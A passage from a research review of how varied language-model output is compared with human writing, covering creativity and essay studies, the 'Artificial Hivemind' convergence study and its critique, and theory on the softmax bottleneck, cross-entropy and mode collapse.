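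Some of the gap comes from phrasing. The models at first wrote longer answers than people did, so Wenger and Kenett reworded the Alternative Uses prompt until the lengths roughly matched. When they then kept only one-word answers, the gap halved from 0.28 to 0.14, with distances of 0.708 for models and 0.850 for people. They conclude that the difference lies in substance, not structure. The one-word result shows a difference in substance, but it also suggests that the 0.28 gap overstates it.

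The reported p-values, as small as $10^{-80}$, are not very informative. Seven models make only 21 pairs per prompt, and each model appears in six of them, so the distances are far from independent. The size of the gap is better evidence. The gap also doesn't seem to depend on which people were tested, because answers that earlier researchers collected in person, before chatbots were common, varied about as much as this group's.

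Asking the models to be creative narrowed the gap but did not close it. A system prompt that demanded bold and original answers and promised the model \$200 for the highest score raised the distance on Alternative Uses from 0.459 to 0.576. A prompt that asked for bland, unoriginal answers also raised it, to 0.492, so some of the gain may come from any change to the default prompt. *Scientists tested the creativity of AI models* (Dolan, 2026) reports that higher temperatures also made the answers more varied but soon turned them into gibberish. The seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, date from around 2024, but the same pattern appeared in much newer models in the story experiment.

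### Essays, and what pooling topics hides

The clearest contrary result comes from *emb-diversity*, in which Su and colleagues compared 826 pairs of essays. The Vendi Scores show the same pattern as the average distances given earlier. For meaning, the human essays scored 89.0 and the machine essays 83.8, a difference of only 6%. For style, the human essays scored 3.3 and the machine essays 1.57.

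However, the design could not have detected models giving similar answers to the same question, because Su and colleagues kept only one human and one machine essay for each question. Adding more essays per question would barely have helped. With ten, only about one pair in 900 would share a question, so the similarity of those essays would hardly affect the average over all pairs. The narrowing in style still shows because stylistic habits carry over from one question to the next.

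A fairer test of content holds the topic fixed. Inoshita, Omura and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Rarity-based Originality Assessment for AI-Assisted Writing*, did this with 1,375 essays by school students and 1,000 by language models on just two topics, car-free cities and the US Electoral College. They had GPT-4.1-mini extract the claims and evidence from each essay, and computed an embedding for each one. A claim's rarity is 1 minus its average cosine similarity to the five most similar claims in the corpus:

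$$\text{rarity}(c) = 1 - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} \cos\big(c, c^{(j)}\big)$$

Claims had an average rarity of 0.170 in the human essays and 0.037 in the machine ones. A typical machine claim therefore had five near-copies, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.96. Evidence was also less rare in the machine essays, at 0.048 against 0.092 in the human ones. The structure of the arguments, such as the number of reasons and rebuttals, varied almost as much in the machine essays as in the human ones.

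A large gap in content therefore appears once the topic is fixed, as it does in the story and creativity experiments, which also compare answers to the same prompt. Pooling probably hid a similar gap in the *emb-diversity* comparison, but this isn't certain because the essays and measures differ. A direct test would measure distances between essays on the same question, using the questions for which the same source has several essays.

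The rarity measure checks whether a claim has close neighbours, so a corpus with many tight clusters could score low and still cover a wide range. Students' misspellings and loose phrasing may also push their claims apart in the embedding space even when the ideas are the same. On the other hand, when the original dataset was built, the models were given sample student essays and near-duplicates were deleted from their output. Both steps should have made the machine essays more varied.

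### Generated chapters and published novels

Prompts can supply variety that a model doesn't produce by default. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (Wilkens, 2026) compared opening chapters by GPT-5 with published novels, including 258 that had won or been shortlisted for major literary prizes. A basic prompt asked for the first chapter of a novel in a given genre. A rich prompt told the model to act as an expert novelist, had it plan the chapter first, and gave it the biography of an imaginary author who closely resembled a real one. The table shows the average cosine similarity within each group, so lower figures mean more variety.

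| Genre | Published novels | GPT-5, basic prompt | GPT-5, rich prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prize-nominated | 0.635 | 0.682 | 0.580 |
| Science fiction | 0.653 | 0.665 | 0.601 |
| Mystery | 0.647 | 0.657 | 0.610 |

With basic prompts, the chapters were more alike than the novels. With rich prompts, they were less alike, which reverses the usual finding.

Part of this reversal may come from how Wilkens represented the texts. Each novel's embedding is an average over long chunks of the book, while each generated chapter fits in a single chunk. Averaging smooths out the peculiarities of individual parts, so it probably makes the novels look more alike than single chapters from them would. The same bias would make the basic-prompt chapters look less uniform by comparison, so the finding that they are uniform is more secure.

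Much of the variety under rich prompts also seems to come from differences between the biographies. Wilkens used 233 biographies for the 1,400 literary chapters, so most appeared several times. Chapters that GPT-5 wrote from the same biography had an average similarity of 0.71, higher than the 0.682 for chapters it wrote without one. A real novelist's books presumably resemble each other too, but Wilkens could not measure by how much, because few authors in the prize group appeared more than once.

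The more varied chapters still didn't match the human range. The average similarity between a rich-prompt chapter and a prize-nominated novel was 0.541, lower than the similarity within either group. The chapters used more present-tense verbs and more words about writing, such as "sentence" and "paper", while the novels used more third-person pronouns and colloquial language.

### News text

*Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory* (Zamaraeva, Flickinger and colleagues, 2025) compares the grammar and vocabulary of opening paragraphs from the New York Times with those of versions written by six models (four sizes of LLaMA, plus Falcon and Mistral). Each model received only the headline and the first three words, and all six models came out before the articles did. The researchers parsed every sentence with a detailed computer grammar of English,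 which records both the word and how it behaves grammatically.

Each of the six models used a narrower vocabulary than the newspaper's writers, but together the models used a wider one. When the researchers compared the human text with the smallest LLaMA's, for example, 5,704 dictionary entries appeared only in the human text and 2,519 only in the model's. When they pooled the text from all six models, 1,721 entries appeared only in the human text and 2,398 only in the models'.

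*More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (Gude, Santos-Rios and colleagues, 2026) applied the same kind of grammar to two generations of models and to New York Times articles from two different years. The human articles changed little between those years. The newer models, which were instruction-tuned (trained further to follow requests), used less varied grammar and especially less varied vocabulary than the older models, which were not. The two generations also differ in other ways, so isolating the effect of tuning requires comparing successive versions of the same model.

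### One model against many authors

Most of these comparisons set a few models against many people, which may be unfair to the models. In *Language models and language change*, Trott imagines two corpora of the same size, one written by a million authors and the other by a single author. Nearly everyone would expect the first to be more varied, but that difference would not show whether the single author's writing is unusually uniform.

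Text in a many-author corpus varies both because each author's writing varies from text to text and because authors differ from each other. The output of one model with one prompt has only the first kind of variation. So a model that varied as much as a typical person would still produce less varied text than a group of people. This objection seems strongest for the style scores in *emb-diversity*, where the human essays presumably come from many students and the machine essays from a handful of models.

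Trott also sees problems with treating a model as one author. A model has learned from far more writing than any person reads, and users can prompt it in many ways. The people on one forum, by contrast, may have come to write alike. The right comparison depends on the question. If a million people start using the same model to write, its output should be compared with the writing of those million people. One person writing repeatedly is the right comparison for testing whether a model is more repetitive than a person.

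Rudnicka and Juzek (2026), in *Beyond "AI Language"*, compared how much writing style varies within and between individual models and people. They analysed texts by twelve models, with about 1,000 per model on each of four topics, such as climate and maths anxiety. Each model had a recognisable style. Claude Haiku 4.5, for instance, used over 30,000 contractions per million words, and GPT-5.4 Mini used about 1,200. The human texts were opinion posts from Reddit and Reuters articles grouped by author. Individual people varied more from text to text than individual models did, and they also differed more from each other.

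This is the right comparison, but the data are biased toward finding more variation in the human texts. Those texts did not answer the models' prompts, and a reporter's articles on different events will vary more than a thousand model essays on one topic. The models also ran at a temperature of 0.5, which reduces variation by making their most likely words even more likely.

Zamaraeva and colleagues compared the grammar of individual authors, using the twelve New York Times writers who had more than 100 sentences each in the data. These writers differed more from each other than from a model, while the models differed little among themselves. The story experiment showed the same pattern, with models near the middle of the human range. Sampling noise may exaggerate the pattern here, since grammatical frequencies from a few hundred sentences are less exact than those from the 27,000 or more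 available for each model.

The objection applies less to Wenger and Kenett, who counted each model as one author and measured distances only between different models and between different people. The models were still closer together than the people were. The objection also applies less to the story triplets in which a model's story was closer to a different model's than to a person's.

None of these studies asked the same person to answer the same prompt repeatedly. Even that experiment would not match the models' situation exactly, because people remember what they wrote and may try to avoid repeating it, while a model normally starts each answer with no record of the others. Thennal D K and Hatzel gave models something close to such a memory. They had the models in each group take turns, showed each one all the group's earlier stories, and asked for a story as different from them as possible.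 A model's stories then matched each other less often, but the models' stories as a whole remained much closer to each other than to the human ones.

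## Whether different models give the same answers

If models from different companies give much the same answers, consulting several of them adds little variety. Much of the current debate starts from one large study and a critique of it.

### The Artificial Hivemind study

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 26,000 open-ended queries that people had typed into a chatbot and selected 100 for testing. One is a request for a short blurb to introduce an invented religion. More than 70 models answered each of the 100 queries 50 times, and the main analysis covers 25 of the models. The measure is again the cosine similarity between embeddings of the answers.

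Individual models often gave similar answers to the same query. For the 25 main models, the average similarity between one model's answers to a query exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Across all the models, the figure was about 70%, because small models' answers vary more. In the Qwen 2.5 family, it was 24% for the 0.5-billion-parameter model and 74% for the 72-billion-parameter model.

Pairs of different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o had an average similarity of 0.81 and sometimes used the same whole phrases. For example, both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" in a product description for iPhone cases, according to The Decoder's *Study warns AI could homogenize human creativity*. The table shows average similarities for four models from different companies. The diagonal shows how similar each model's answers were to one another.

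| | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.882 | 0.814 | 0.751 | 0.769 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.814 | 0.863 | 0.760 | 0.776 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.887 | 0.754 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.769 | 0.776 | 0.754 | 0.857 |

These averages also show how far apart the models are. If $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the similarities within two models and $s_{AB}$ is the similarity between them, the squared distance between the centres of their answers is

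$$\delta^2 = s_A + s_B - 2s_{AB}$$

For GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, $\delta^2$ is 0.882 + 0.887 − 1.502 = 0.267. The variance of each model's answers around its own centre is only about 0.12, so the two models occupy noticeably different regions. For GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, $\delta^2$ is 0.117, about the same as the variance within each model. Answers from different models are therefore similar, but much less similar than answers from the same model.

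Jiang and colleagues also pooled the 1,250 answers that the 25 models gave to each query, took the 50 most similar, and counted how many models had written them. The average was about 8. They treat this as strong convergence, because the count would be 1 if every model's answers were distinct from the others'. Schaeffer and colleagues calculated the count at the opposite extreme. If it made no difference which model wrote an answer, the 50 would amount to a random draw, which would miss any given model with probability about 0.125 and so include $25 \times 0.875 \approx 21.9$ models on average. The observed 8 is closer to complete separation than to complete mixing. The count is hard to interpret, though, because nobody has measured it for 25 writers known to be diverse.

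### Choosing a baseline

Whether a similarity of 0.8 is high depends on the null baseline, the similarity expected if the models were not converging. Jiang and colleagues based theirs on pairs of answers to different queries. When Schaeffer and colleagues repeated this calculation, the median similarity was about 0.11, and only about one pair in 2,000 exceeded 0.8.

However, this baseline is very easy to beat. One of these pairs might be the blurb for the religion and an explanation of what would happen if the air held twice as much oxygen, and any two writers who stick to the same topic will produce more similar texts than that.

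Schaeffer and colleagues proposed a stricter one, namely the similarity between answers to the same query that express different ideas, such as the metaphors "time is a river" and "time is a thief". They used the original study's answers from 43 models and identified different ideas in two ways. For 50 queries, an algorithm clustered the embeddings. For 15 queries, the language model Claude Fable 5 read 100 answers per query and assigned each answer to one core idea.

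| Pairs of answers | Median similarity | Share above 0.7 | Share above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same query, different ideas (labels from Claude) | 0.703 | 54% | 20% |
| Same query, different clusters | 0.723 | 61% | 32% |
| Same query, all pairs in the original study | – | 81% | 61% |

The last row comes from a run with min-p, an alternative sampling method, but the figures for ordinary sampling were at least as high. Pairs in the original study therefore exceeded 0.8 about two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. Some convergence remains under this stricter baseline, but far less than the comparison with unrelated queries suggested.

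The stricter baseline shows how similar answers would be if no two shared an idea. People who answer the same query do share ideas, so comparing models with people instead could make the excess similarity smaller. It could also make the excess larger, because the baseline uses only model answers, and their shared style may have raised the baseline.

A fixed similarity threshold is unreliable because the similarity between clusters of answers varied widely across queries, from 0.26 to 0.90. It exceeded 0.8 for 11 of the 50 queries, and for those 11, a score above 0.8 is almost no evidence that two answers share an idea. Across the 15 queries with labels, a pair of answers with the same idea had a higher cosine similarity than a pair with different ideas only about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

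The same caution applies to other measurements of agreement between vendors. *Same Lesson, Different Story* (2026) had Phi, Qwen and Llama models write stories based on proverbs, and reports similarities of 0.78 to 0.88 between models. Some of that similarity comes from the task, because even different stories about one proverb share its lesson. The story and creativity experiments with human comparison groups are better evidence, and they found that different models' responses were more alike than different people's.

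### Metaphors about time

In the best-known example from the original paper, 25 models were asked for a metaphor about time. The paper described their answers as forming "just two primary clusters", one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. The Decoder repeated this description in its report.

The description is based on a plot that shows only the first two directions from a principal component analysis (PCA) of the answers. Schaeffer and colleagues reproduced the plot with a nearly identical prompt, twelve topics and fifteen mostly newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. The first two directions accounted for only 25% to 41% of the variance, and reaching 90% took 60 to 110 directions. If the answers had formed two tight clusters, the direction between them would have accounted for most of the variance. In the original study's time metaphors from 43 models, the first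 two directions accounted for even less, 18% to 19%.

This rules out two tight clusters but does not show that the answers are varied, because the variance of sentence embeddings usually tapers off gradually over many directions, as Schaeffer and colleagues point out. Their clustering tests are less conclusive. Most found many more than two clusters, but two of the three methods found only one to three on smaller samples of the original study's answers.

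The clearest evidence comes from the labels for what each answer compares time to.

| Time compared to | 15 newer models, all 750 answers | 15 newer models, 617 answers with one metaphor | 43 models from the original study, 2,150 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A river | 80.5% | 85.1% | 90.2% |
| A thief or pickpocket | 16.4% | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| A weaver or tapestry | 13.6% | 3.9% | 3.3% |
| A sculptor | 18.4% | 3.6% | 1.3% |

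The first and last columns can add up to more than 100% because some answers list several metaphors. In every column, the river dominates and the weaver is a small minority. The paper's description was therefore wrong, but the answers look more uniform than it suggested, because only one metaphor dominates.

Models also make rarer comparisons, including to fire, currency, trains and glaciers. The newer models produced 37 comparisons in all, but 26 of these appear only in answers that list several metaphors, and only five of the fifteen models gave such answers. Many of the rarer comparisons therefore reflect a habit of listing options. They still matter for remedies, because they show that at least some models can produce alternatives without retraining.

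Answers about time are also unusually repetitive. Schaeffer and colleagues had Claude label the ideas in 100 answers on each of the twelve topics. The most common idea accounted for 68% of the answers about time and 72% of those about change, but only 23% to 24% for nature, beauty, hope, food and silence. In nine of the twelve topics, no idea accounted for a majority of the answers.

However, the embeddings of the answers differ between models. When every model contributes the same number of answers, the total variance is the average variance within models plus the variance between the models' centres. Averaged over the twelve topics, the total was 0.341, of which 0.191 was within models and 0.150, or 44%, was between them. On the topic of time, the share between models was 52%, even though most answers used the same metaphor.

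Format probably explains some of this. Three Gemini models answered with a list of metaphors in more than 80% of cases, while the OpenAI models never did. Answers from different models can therefore express the same idea but have embeddings that are far apart, just as answers with different ideas can have embeddings that are close together.

### How a cloud can shrink and gain dimensions

Of the twelve topics, time has the smallest spread within a language model but nearly the highest effective rank. A simple model shows how both can be true.

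Suppose a language model gives two kinds of answer. Within each kind, the answers vary around a centre with a total variance of 0.10, divided equally among 20 directions. The two centres differ along a 21st direction, and the squared distance between them is 0.40. If a fraction $q$ of the answers are of the first kind, the variance along the 21st direction is $q(1-q) \times 0.40$. This variance is largest when the two kinds are equally common and zero when all the answers are of one kind.

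| Shares of the two kinds | Total variance (spread) | Effective rank | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0.200 | 8.9 | 3.8 |
| 95% and 5% | 0.119 | 19.2 | 16.4 |
| 100% and 0% | 0.100 | 20.0 | 20.0 |

As the second idea disappears, the spread halves and the effective rank more than doubles. With two common ideas, half the variance lies along the line between them, so the cloud of answers is long and thin. When only one idea is left, the answers differ only in small details of wording, and these differences point in all directions. Something like this probably happens with the river in the answers about time.

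A model that settled on a single metaphor would lose variety in the ordinary sense, but its answers could gain dimensions by both standard counts. This is a serious problem for describing repetitive output as "lower-dimensional". The spread of the answers and the share that use the most common idea are better measures of whether models give the same answers. Effective rank is useful alongside them, but a high value does not show that the ideas are diverse.

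### The revised paper

Schaeffer and colleagues published their critique on 29 September 2026, and Jiang and colleagues posted a revised version of their paper on 6 October. The revision calls the weaver a "secondary" cluster instead of one of two primary ones. Its claims about the baseline and about whether the remedy has to come from training are also more cautious. Its plans for future work include tests of other sampling methods as well as new training objectives.

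The revised paper's limitations section acknowledges that the contrast between river and weaver may oversimplify the answers, and that embeddings may miss some creative variation. But the paper keeps its main measurements and still describes the effect as "pronounced" and a long-term safety risk.

The revision does not cite the critique, and Jiang and colleagues do not seem to have replied to it separately. They had shared their data with the critics, so they may have known about the objections, but the close dates do not prove that the critique prompted the changes.

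Both groups found that answers from the same model tend to be similar. The critics tested fifteen models and found an average within-model similarity of 0.805, in line with the original result, so newer models still seem to repeat themselves. The groups disagree about how much of that similarity comes simply from answering the same question, and neither group can settle this without human answers for comparison.

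### Why vendors' models might agree

There are three common explanations for why different companies' models give similar answers. The models may be trained on much the same web text, on each other's outputs, or on similar preference data in post-training. Jiang and colleagues say their study does not establish the cause.

An explanation has to account for both why each model's answers become less varied and why different models converge on similar answers. Most of the available experiments address only the first. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026), for instance, ran the same 100 queries on successive post-training stages of Olmo 3 and of Tülu 3, an open model family built on Meta's Llama 3.1. For those stages, it measured how similar one model's answers were to each other, which can help locate where repetition begins but does little to explain why models from different vendors give similar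 answers.

Shared web text is a plausible cause, because any model trained on a large sample of human writing will encounter the river metaphor often. Testing this properly would require knowing how much the companies' training data overlap. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) notes that audits have found persistent gaps in what developers disclose about pretraining, so outsiders mostly cannot measure the overlap.

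The similarity tables in the Hivemind paper allow a rough test of whether pretraining largely determines where a model's answers lie. If it does, Tülu 3 70B and Meta's own Llama 3.1 70B Instruct should be especially close, because they share a base model and differ in post-training. Their average similarity is 0.761, but Tülu's similarity to the May 2024 version of GPT-4o is 0.796. Llama's answers vary more than GPT-4o's, which lowers the first figure somewhat, but Tülu is still closer to GPT-4o after correcting for this with the formula for $\delta^2$.

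This suggests that post-training can make a model's output less like its sibling's and more like that of another company's model. But this is only one comparison, and the embeddings also reflect length and format. Shared web text could also play a role, since GPT-4o and Llama may have learned from many of the same pages.

Some experiments support the idea that models learn from each other. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026) cites work in which models trained on another model's output inherited its traits. This can happen without a company deliberately copying a competitor, because text from popular chatbots is now common on the web. The experiments show that models can inherit traits this way, but not how much of the agreement between commercial models this explains.

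Similar preference data could also make different companies' models give similar answers, if their raters reward the same kind of answer. *How Language Models Learn Taste* cites evidence that a generic preference dataset can give a model new preferences, and that for Tülu the choice of preference data mattered more than the training algorithm. Both findings are about the effect on a single model. To test whether shared preference data makes models more alike, researchers would need to train different base models on the same preference data and check whether their answers become more similar.

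Post-training does not narrow all companies' models equally. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) drew ten answers from each model to each of 200 questions and grouped those that meant the same. The ten answers to a question formed an average of 3.6 groups for Qwen3-14B, 7.3 for Llama 3.2 3B and 7.9 for Mistral 7B, compared with 9.3 for Qwen's base model. The paper concludes that alignment training causes the loss of variety, but the comparison includes a base model only for Qwen, and the three assistants also differ greatly in size.

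## What pretraining and the output layer contribute

Base models give more varied answers than the assistants built from them, but they could still vary less than people. The output layer, which turns hidden states into logits, and the pretraining objective might both narrow a model's output before any post-training, but neither seems to force narrow output. In comparisons with human text, base models' short continuations are slightly less varied and their long ones are too random.

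### The softmax bottleneck

The output layer multiplies the last hidden state, a list of $D$ numbers, by a matrix $W$ to get a logit for each of the $V$ tokens in the vocabulary. $D$, the model's hidden width, is usually a few thousand, while $V$ is often 50,000 or more.

Suppose we stack the hidden states for many different contexts into a matrix $H$, with one row per context. The matrix of logits is then $HW^\top$. Its rank, which is the number of rows that are not weighted sums of other rows, is at most $D$. To get log-probabilities, softmax subtracts one number $z_i$ from every logit in row $i$:

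$$\log P = HW^\top - z\,\mathbf{1}^\top$$

The subtraction can add at most 1 to the rank, so the matrix of log-probabilities has rank at most $D + 1$. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) introduced this limit. *Sigsoftmax* (2018) restates the theorem that if the true log-probabilities of a language have rank above $D + 1$, the model must get the probabilities wrong in at least one context, however well its developers train it.

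This limit is a weaker reason for low-dimensional output than it seems. If $D = 2$ and all the tokens lie on a circle, a hidden state that points toward a token gives that token the highest logit, and lengthening the hidden state raises the token's probability. Godey and Artzi (2026) prove in *Lost in Backpropagation* that two dimensions are enough to give the most likely token its correct probability, to any precision, for a vocabulary of any size.

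If a model's hidden state has too few dimensions, the model can't choose evenly among some sets of tokens. Suppose the hidden state is two-dimensional and the output vectors of four tokens point north, south, east and west. North and south get equal logits only if the hidden state points due east or west, or is zero, and then east or west is at least as likely as either of them. The model therefore can't offer an even choice between north and south alone. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026) gives the general rule that, with a large enough vocabulary, a model can represent every even choice among $k$ tokens if and only if its hidden width is at least $2k$.

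A width of 4,096 therefore lets a model assign equal probability to 2,048 tokens. Trained models may need more width than this, because their embeddings cannot take arbitrary positions and their output should tolerate small errors. Still, few sentences have thousands of equally good next words, so this limit is unlikely to explain why models repeatedly compare time to a river.

Godey and Artzi argue that the output layer does more harm during training. Training adjusts the weights using a gradient, the direction of change that would reduce the loss. The gradient starts with one number per token in the vocabulary, and the output layer passes back only the part that fits into $D$ dimensions. In five model families, this step removed 95% to 99% of the gradient's size. Godey and Artzi also trained eight 2-billion-parameter models that differed only in the rank of the output layer, from 32 to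 4,096. The highest-rank model needed about 700 million tokens to reach the loss that the lowest-rank model reached after 11 billion.

That slows learning, but slow learning does not necessarily make output narrow. In another of their experiments, the models had to learn an artificial language in which every sequence repeats a single token. When the vocabulary was very large, the models failed by inserting wrong tokens, which made their sequences more varied than the language itself.

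### Low rank over whole sequences

The softmax bottleneck concerns one token at a time. In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) found a related low-rank pattern over longer stretches of text. They built a matrix with one row for each opening passage, or history. Each column pairs a later passage, or future, with a candidate next token. Each entry is that token's logit after the history followed by the future, minus the average logit over all tokens. If the columns included every possible future, a row would hold everything needed to generate text from that history.

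They computed parts of this matrix, with up to about 10,000 histories and 10,000 futures, for two sizes of OLMo and for small Llama, Gemma and Mamba models. The singular values of a matrix measure how much each independent pattern contributes to it. The $i$-th largest singular value was roughly proportional to $i^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha = 0.536$ for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo and slightly above 0.5 for most of the others.

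When the exponent is above 0.5, a fixed number of patterns approximates the matrix to a given accuracy, no matter how large the matrix is. When it is below 0.5, the number of patterns needed for high accuracy grows in proportion to the matrix's size. An untrained OLMo had an exponent of 0.374, so the low-rank structure comes from training, and it appeared early in pretraining. Golowich and colleagues also show that this structure does not follow from the softmax bottleneck.

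This let the researchers continue a prompt without giving it to the model during generation. They combined the model's logits for unrelated prompts, some of them random strings of tokens, and the result was closer to the model's real predictions than several baselines were.

"Approximately low-rank" is a loose description, though. A follow-up paper, *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025), reports that the approximation error for a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 fell as roughly the $-0.1$ power of the rank, so multiplying the rank by ten would reduce the error by only about a fifth.

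A model can have low logit rank and still produce varied output. If a model gives every token the same probability in every context, each entry in its matrix of log-probabilities is $-\log V$, so all the rows are identical and the rank is 1. (It is 0 if one subtracts the average, as Golowich and colleagues do.) Yet the model's entropy is $\log V$ per token, the highest possible. Conversely, if a model assigns a different token to each of $V$ contexts, with a high logit for that token and zero for all the others, its logit matrix has rank $V$, but it almost always gives the same answer to any one prompt.

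Golowich and colleagues prove that a model with logit rank $d$ is equivalent to a simpler kind of model that stores the text so far as $d$ numbers. So the rank limits the ways a prompt can change what comes next, but not how many different texts can follow one prompt. The finding also includes no comparison with human writing, because computing the same matrix for it would require knowing the true probabilities behind it, which nobody does.

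### Why cross-entropy favours coverage

In pretraining, the loss for each token is $-\log q$, where $q$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The average of this loss is the cross-entropy, and it splits into two parts:

$$\text{cross-entropy} = H(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_a p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

Here $p$ is the distribution of the data and $H(p)$ is its entropy, which training cannot change. The KL divergence is the excess loss, measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. It is zero only when the model's probabilities match those of the data.

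If two continuations are equally common in the data, a model that gives each a probability of 0.5 has an average loss of 0.69. A model that gives them probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 has an average loss of 2.31, because its loss is very high each time the less likely one appears. A third model gives 0.45 to each and the remaining 0.1 to something that never occurs, and its average loss is 0.80. Nearly excluding something people write therefore raises the loss much more than adding something they don't. A model that cannot fit the data exactly should tend to err toward too much variety, at least if this asymmetry dominates.

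Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, make part of this precise. They consider the share of responses in the data to which the model assigns at most $1/N$ of their true probability. They prove that next-token training tends to keep this share small if the model can represent the data distribution. Their guarantee does not weaken for longer responses, even though the KL divergence over whole responses usually grows with length. In their experiments on a graph puzzle, however, the share sometimes grew during training while the KL divergence kept falling.

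Coverage in this sense is also a weak requirement. With $N = 10$, a metaphor that 5% of people use still counts as covered if it appears in 1% of the model's answers. A model that fits its data perfectly will reproduce any habits in the data, such as comparing time to a river. The argument applies only to the data in the loss. Fine-tuning on a narrow set of examples shifts a model toward those examples, and reward training has a different objective.

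### Too narrow or too varied

Real training stops short of a perfect fit. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, worked out whether the remaining error makes a model too narrow or too varied. Their measure is the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt are identical:

$$C(p) = \sum_a p(a)^2$$

The inverse, $1/C(p)$, is an effective number of answers. With ten equally likely answers, $C$ is 0.1 and the effective number is 10. The participation ratio has the same formula but uses shares of variance instead of probabilities of answers. Long texts almost never repeat exactly, so for them a similarity score between 0 and 1 replaces the test for whether two texts are identical.

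The collision ratio is $R = C(q)/C(p)$, where $q$ is the model and $p$ is the target, such as human answers. A ratio of 2 means the model has half as many effective answers as the target. Skobelev and colleagues call a ratio above 1 mode collapse, and a ratio below 1 is over-dispersion.

Now imagine training the same model many times on different samples of data. Let $b$ be the average of the resulting distributions minus the target. The expected ratio is then

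$$\mathbb{E}[R] = 1 + \frac{1}{C(p)}\Big[\text{variance} + \lVert b\rVert^2 + 2\,p\cdot b\Big]$$

where the variance is how much the fitted probabilities differ from one training run to another, added up over all answers. The variance and the squared bias can't be negative, so they push toward collapse. For example, suppose the target is a fair coin, and limited data leave half of the models at 60/40 and the other half at 40/60. On average they are unbiased, but each has a collision probability of 0.52 instead of 0.5, so $R$ is 1.04.

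The last term can be positive or negative. If the target is 90/10 and every model is still at 50/50, then $b$ is $(-0.4, 0.4)$. The squared bias is 0.32 and the last term is $-0.64$, which gives an $R$ of about 0.61. Limited training can therefore leave a model either more or less concentrated than its target.

Skobelev and colleagues also prove a limit on the size of the error:

$$|C(p) - C(q)| \le \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}$$

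If human answers have an effective number of 10 and the KL divergence is 0.01, then $C(p)$ is 0.1 and the model's $C(q)$ is at most $0.1 + \sqrt{0.01} = 0.2$, so the model's effective number is at least 5.

The bound stops being useful for long answers because each token's excess loss adds to the total. A 500-token response with 0.01 nats of excess loss per token has a total KL divergence of 5 nats. The bound then allows a gap of up to 2.24, but two collision probabilities can never differ by more than 1. At this error rate, the bound is uninformative from 100 tokens onward. Skobelev and colleagues acknowledge that it provides no useful numerical limit for their own experiment on computer programs.

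### Three experiments on fitting a target

Their first experiment used two artificial languages with known probabilities. For the first language, the researchers trained 100 small models from random weights at each of 100 amounts of data. The models with the least data produced output that was too varied, and most of the others produced output that was too narrow. For the second language, the models began with a strong preference for 32 common tokens. After fine-tuning on 500 sequences, their collision probability was still about 4.5 times the target's. In both languages, most of the narrowing came from the variance and squared bias, as expected with limited data.

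The other two experiments fine-tuned four existing models on human data: two from Google's Gemma family and two from Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family, with 2 to 4 billion parameters. One experiment used three large opinion surveys, with prompts that each described a demographic group and asked for that group's answer to a multiple-choice question. Before fine-tuning, three of the models had median collision ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, while Qwen3.5-2B was close to 1. Beyond about 3,000 examples, all four were within 10% of 1 on every survey. Fine-tuning on fewer examples could move the ratio away from 1. On the General Social Survey, Qwen3.5-2B went from 0.99 to 2.22 before returning to near 1.

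The distance between the models' answer distributions and the human ones also fell sharply, so the models came closer to humans in which answers they gave as well as in how varied those answers were.

The last experiment compared programs written for the same task, using CodeNet, a collection of human solutions to programming problems. Similarity here means similar code structure. The last column of the table covers all problems, while the other columns cover only those the researchers could score both before and after fine-tuning.

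| Model | Median ratio before | Median ratio after | Valid Python before fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.04 | 0.97 | 95% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 0.74 | 0.92 | 43% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 0.84 | 1.00 | 14% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.64 | 0.97 | 99% |

Both Qwen models initially wrote more varied programs than people did. This contradicts the idea that language models are always narrower, but some of the extra variety may be of little use. The human programs had all passed the problem's tests, whereas the generated programs only had to be valid Python, and there are more ways to write a wrong program than a right one. The two Qwen models also produced valid Python least often.

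These results suggest that training on enough examples from the right population can restore variety. They don't show how varied models are straight after pretraining. Skobelev and colleagues call the four models they started from base models, but all four had already been instruction-tuned.

### Base models compared with their training text

The most direct test is to compare a base model's output with its training data, which is possible only when that data is public. In *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, Wu and Farnia (2026) did this for OLMo and two older open models, Pythia and GPT-Neo. They took 20,000 openings of three to five tokens from the training data and had the model continue each one for two to four tokens.

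The training data contain only one continuation for each sampled opening, so Wu and Farnia could not measure variety separately for each opening. Instead, they divided the Vendi Score for the pairs of opening and continuation by the score for the openings alone. The table gives results for plain sampling, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged.

| Model | Training text | Model's continuations | Shortfall |
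|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | 338.6 | 297.3 | 12% |
| Pythia | 262.6 | 241.8 | 8% |
| GPT-Neo | 260.0 | 238.5 | 8% |

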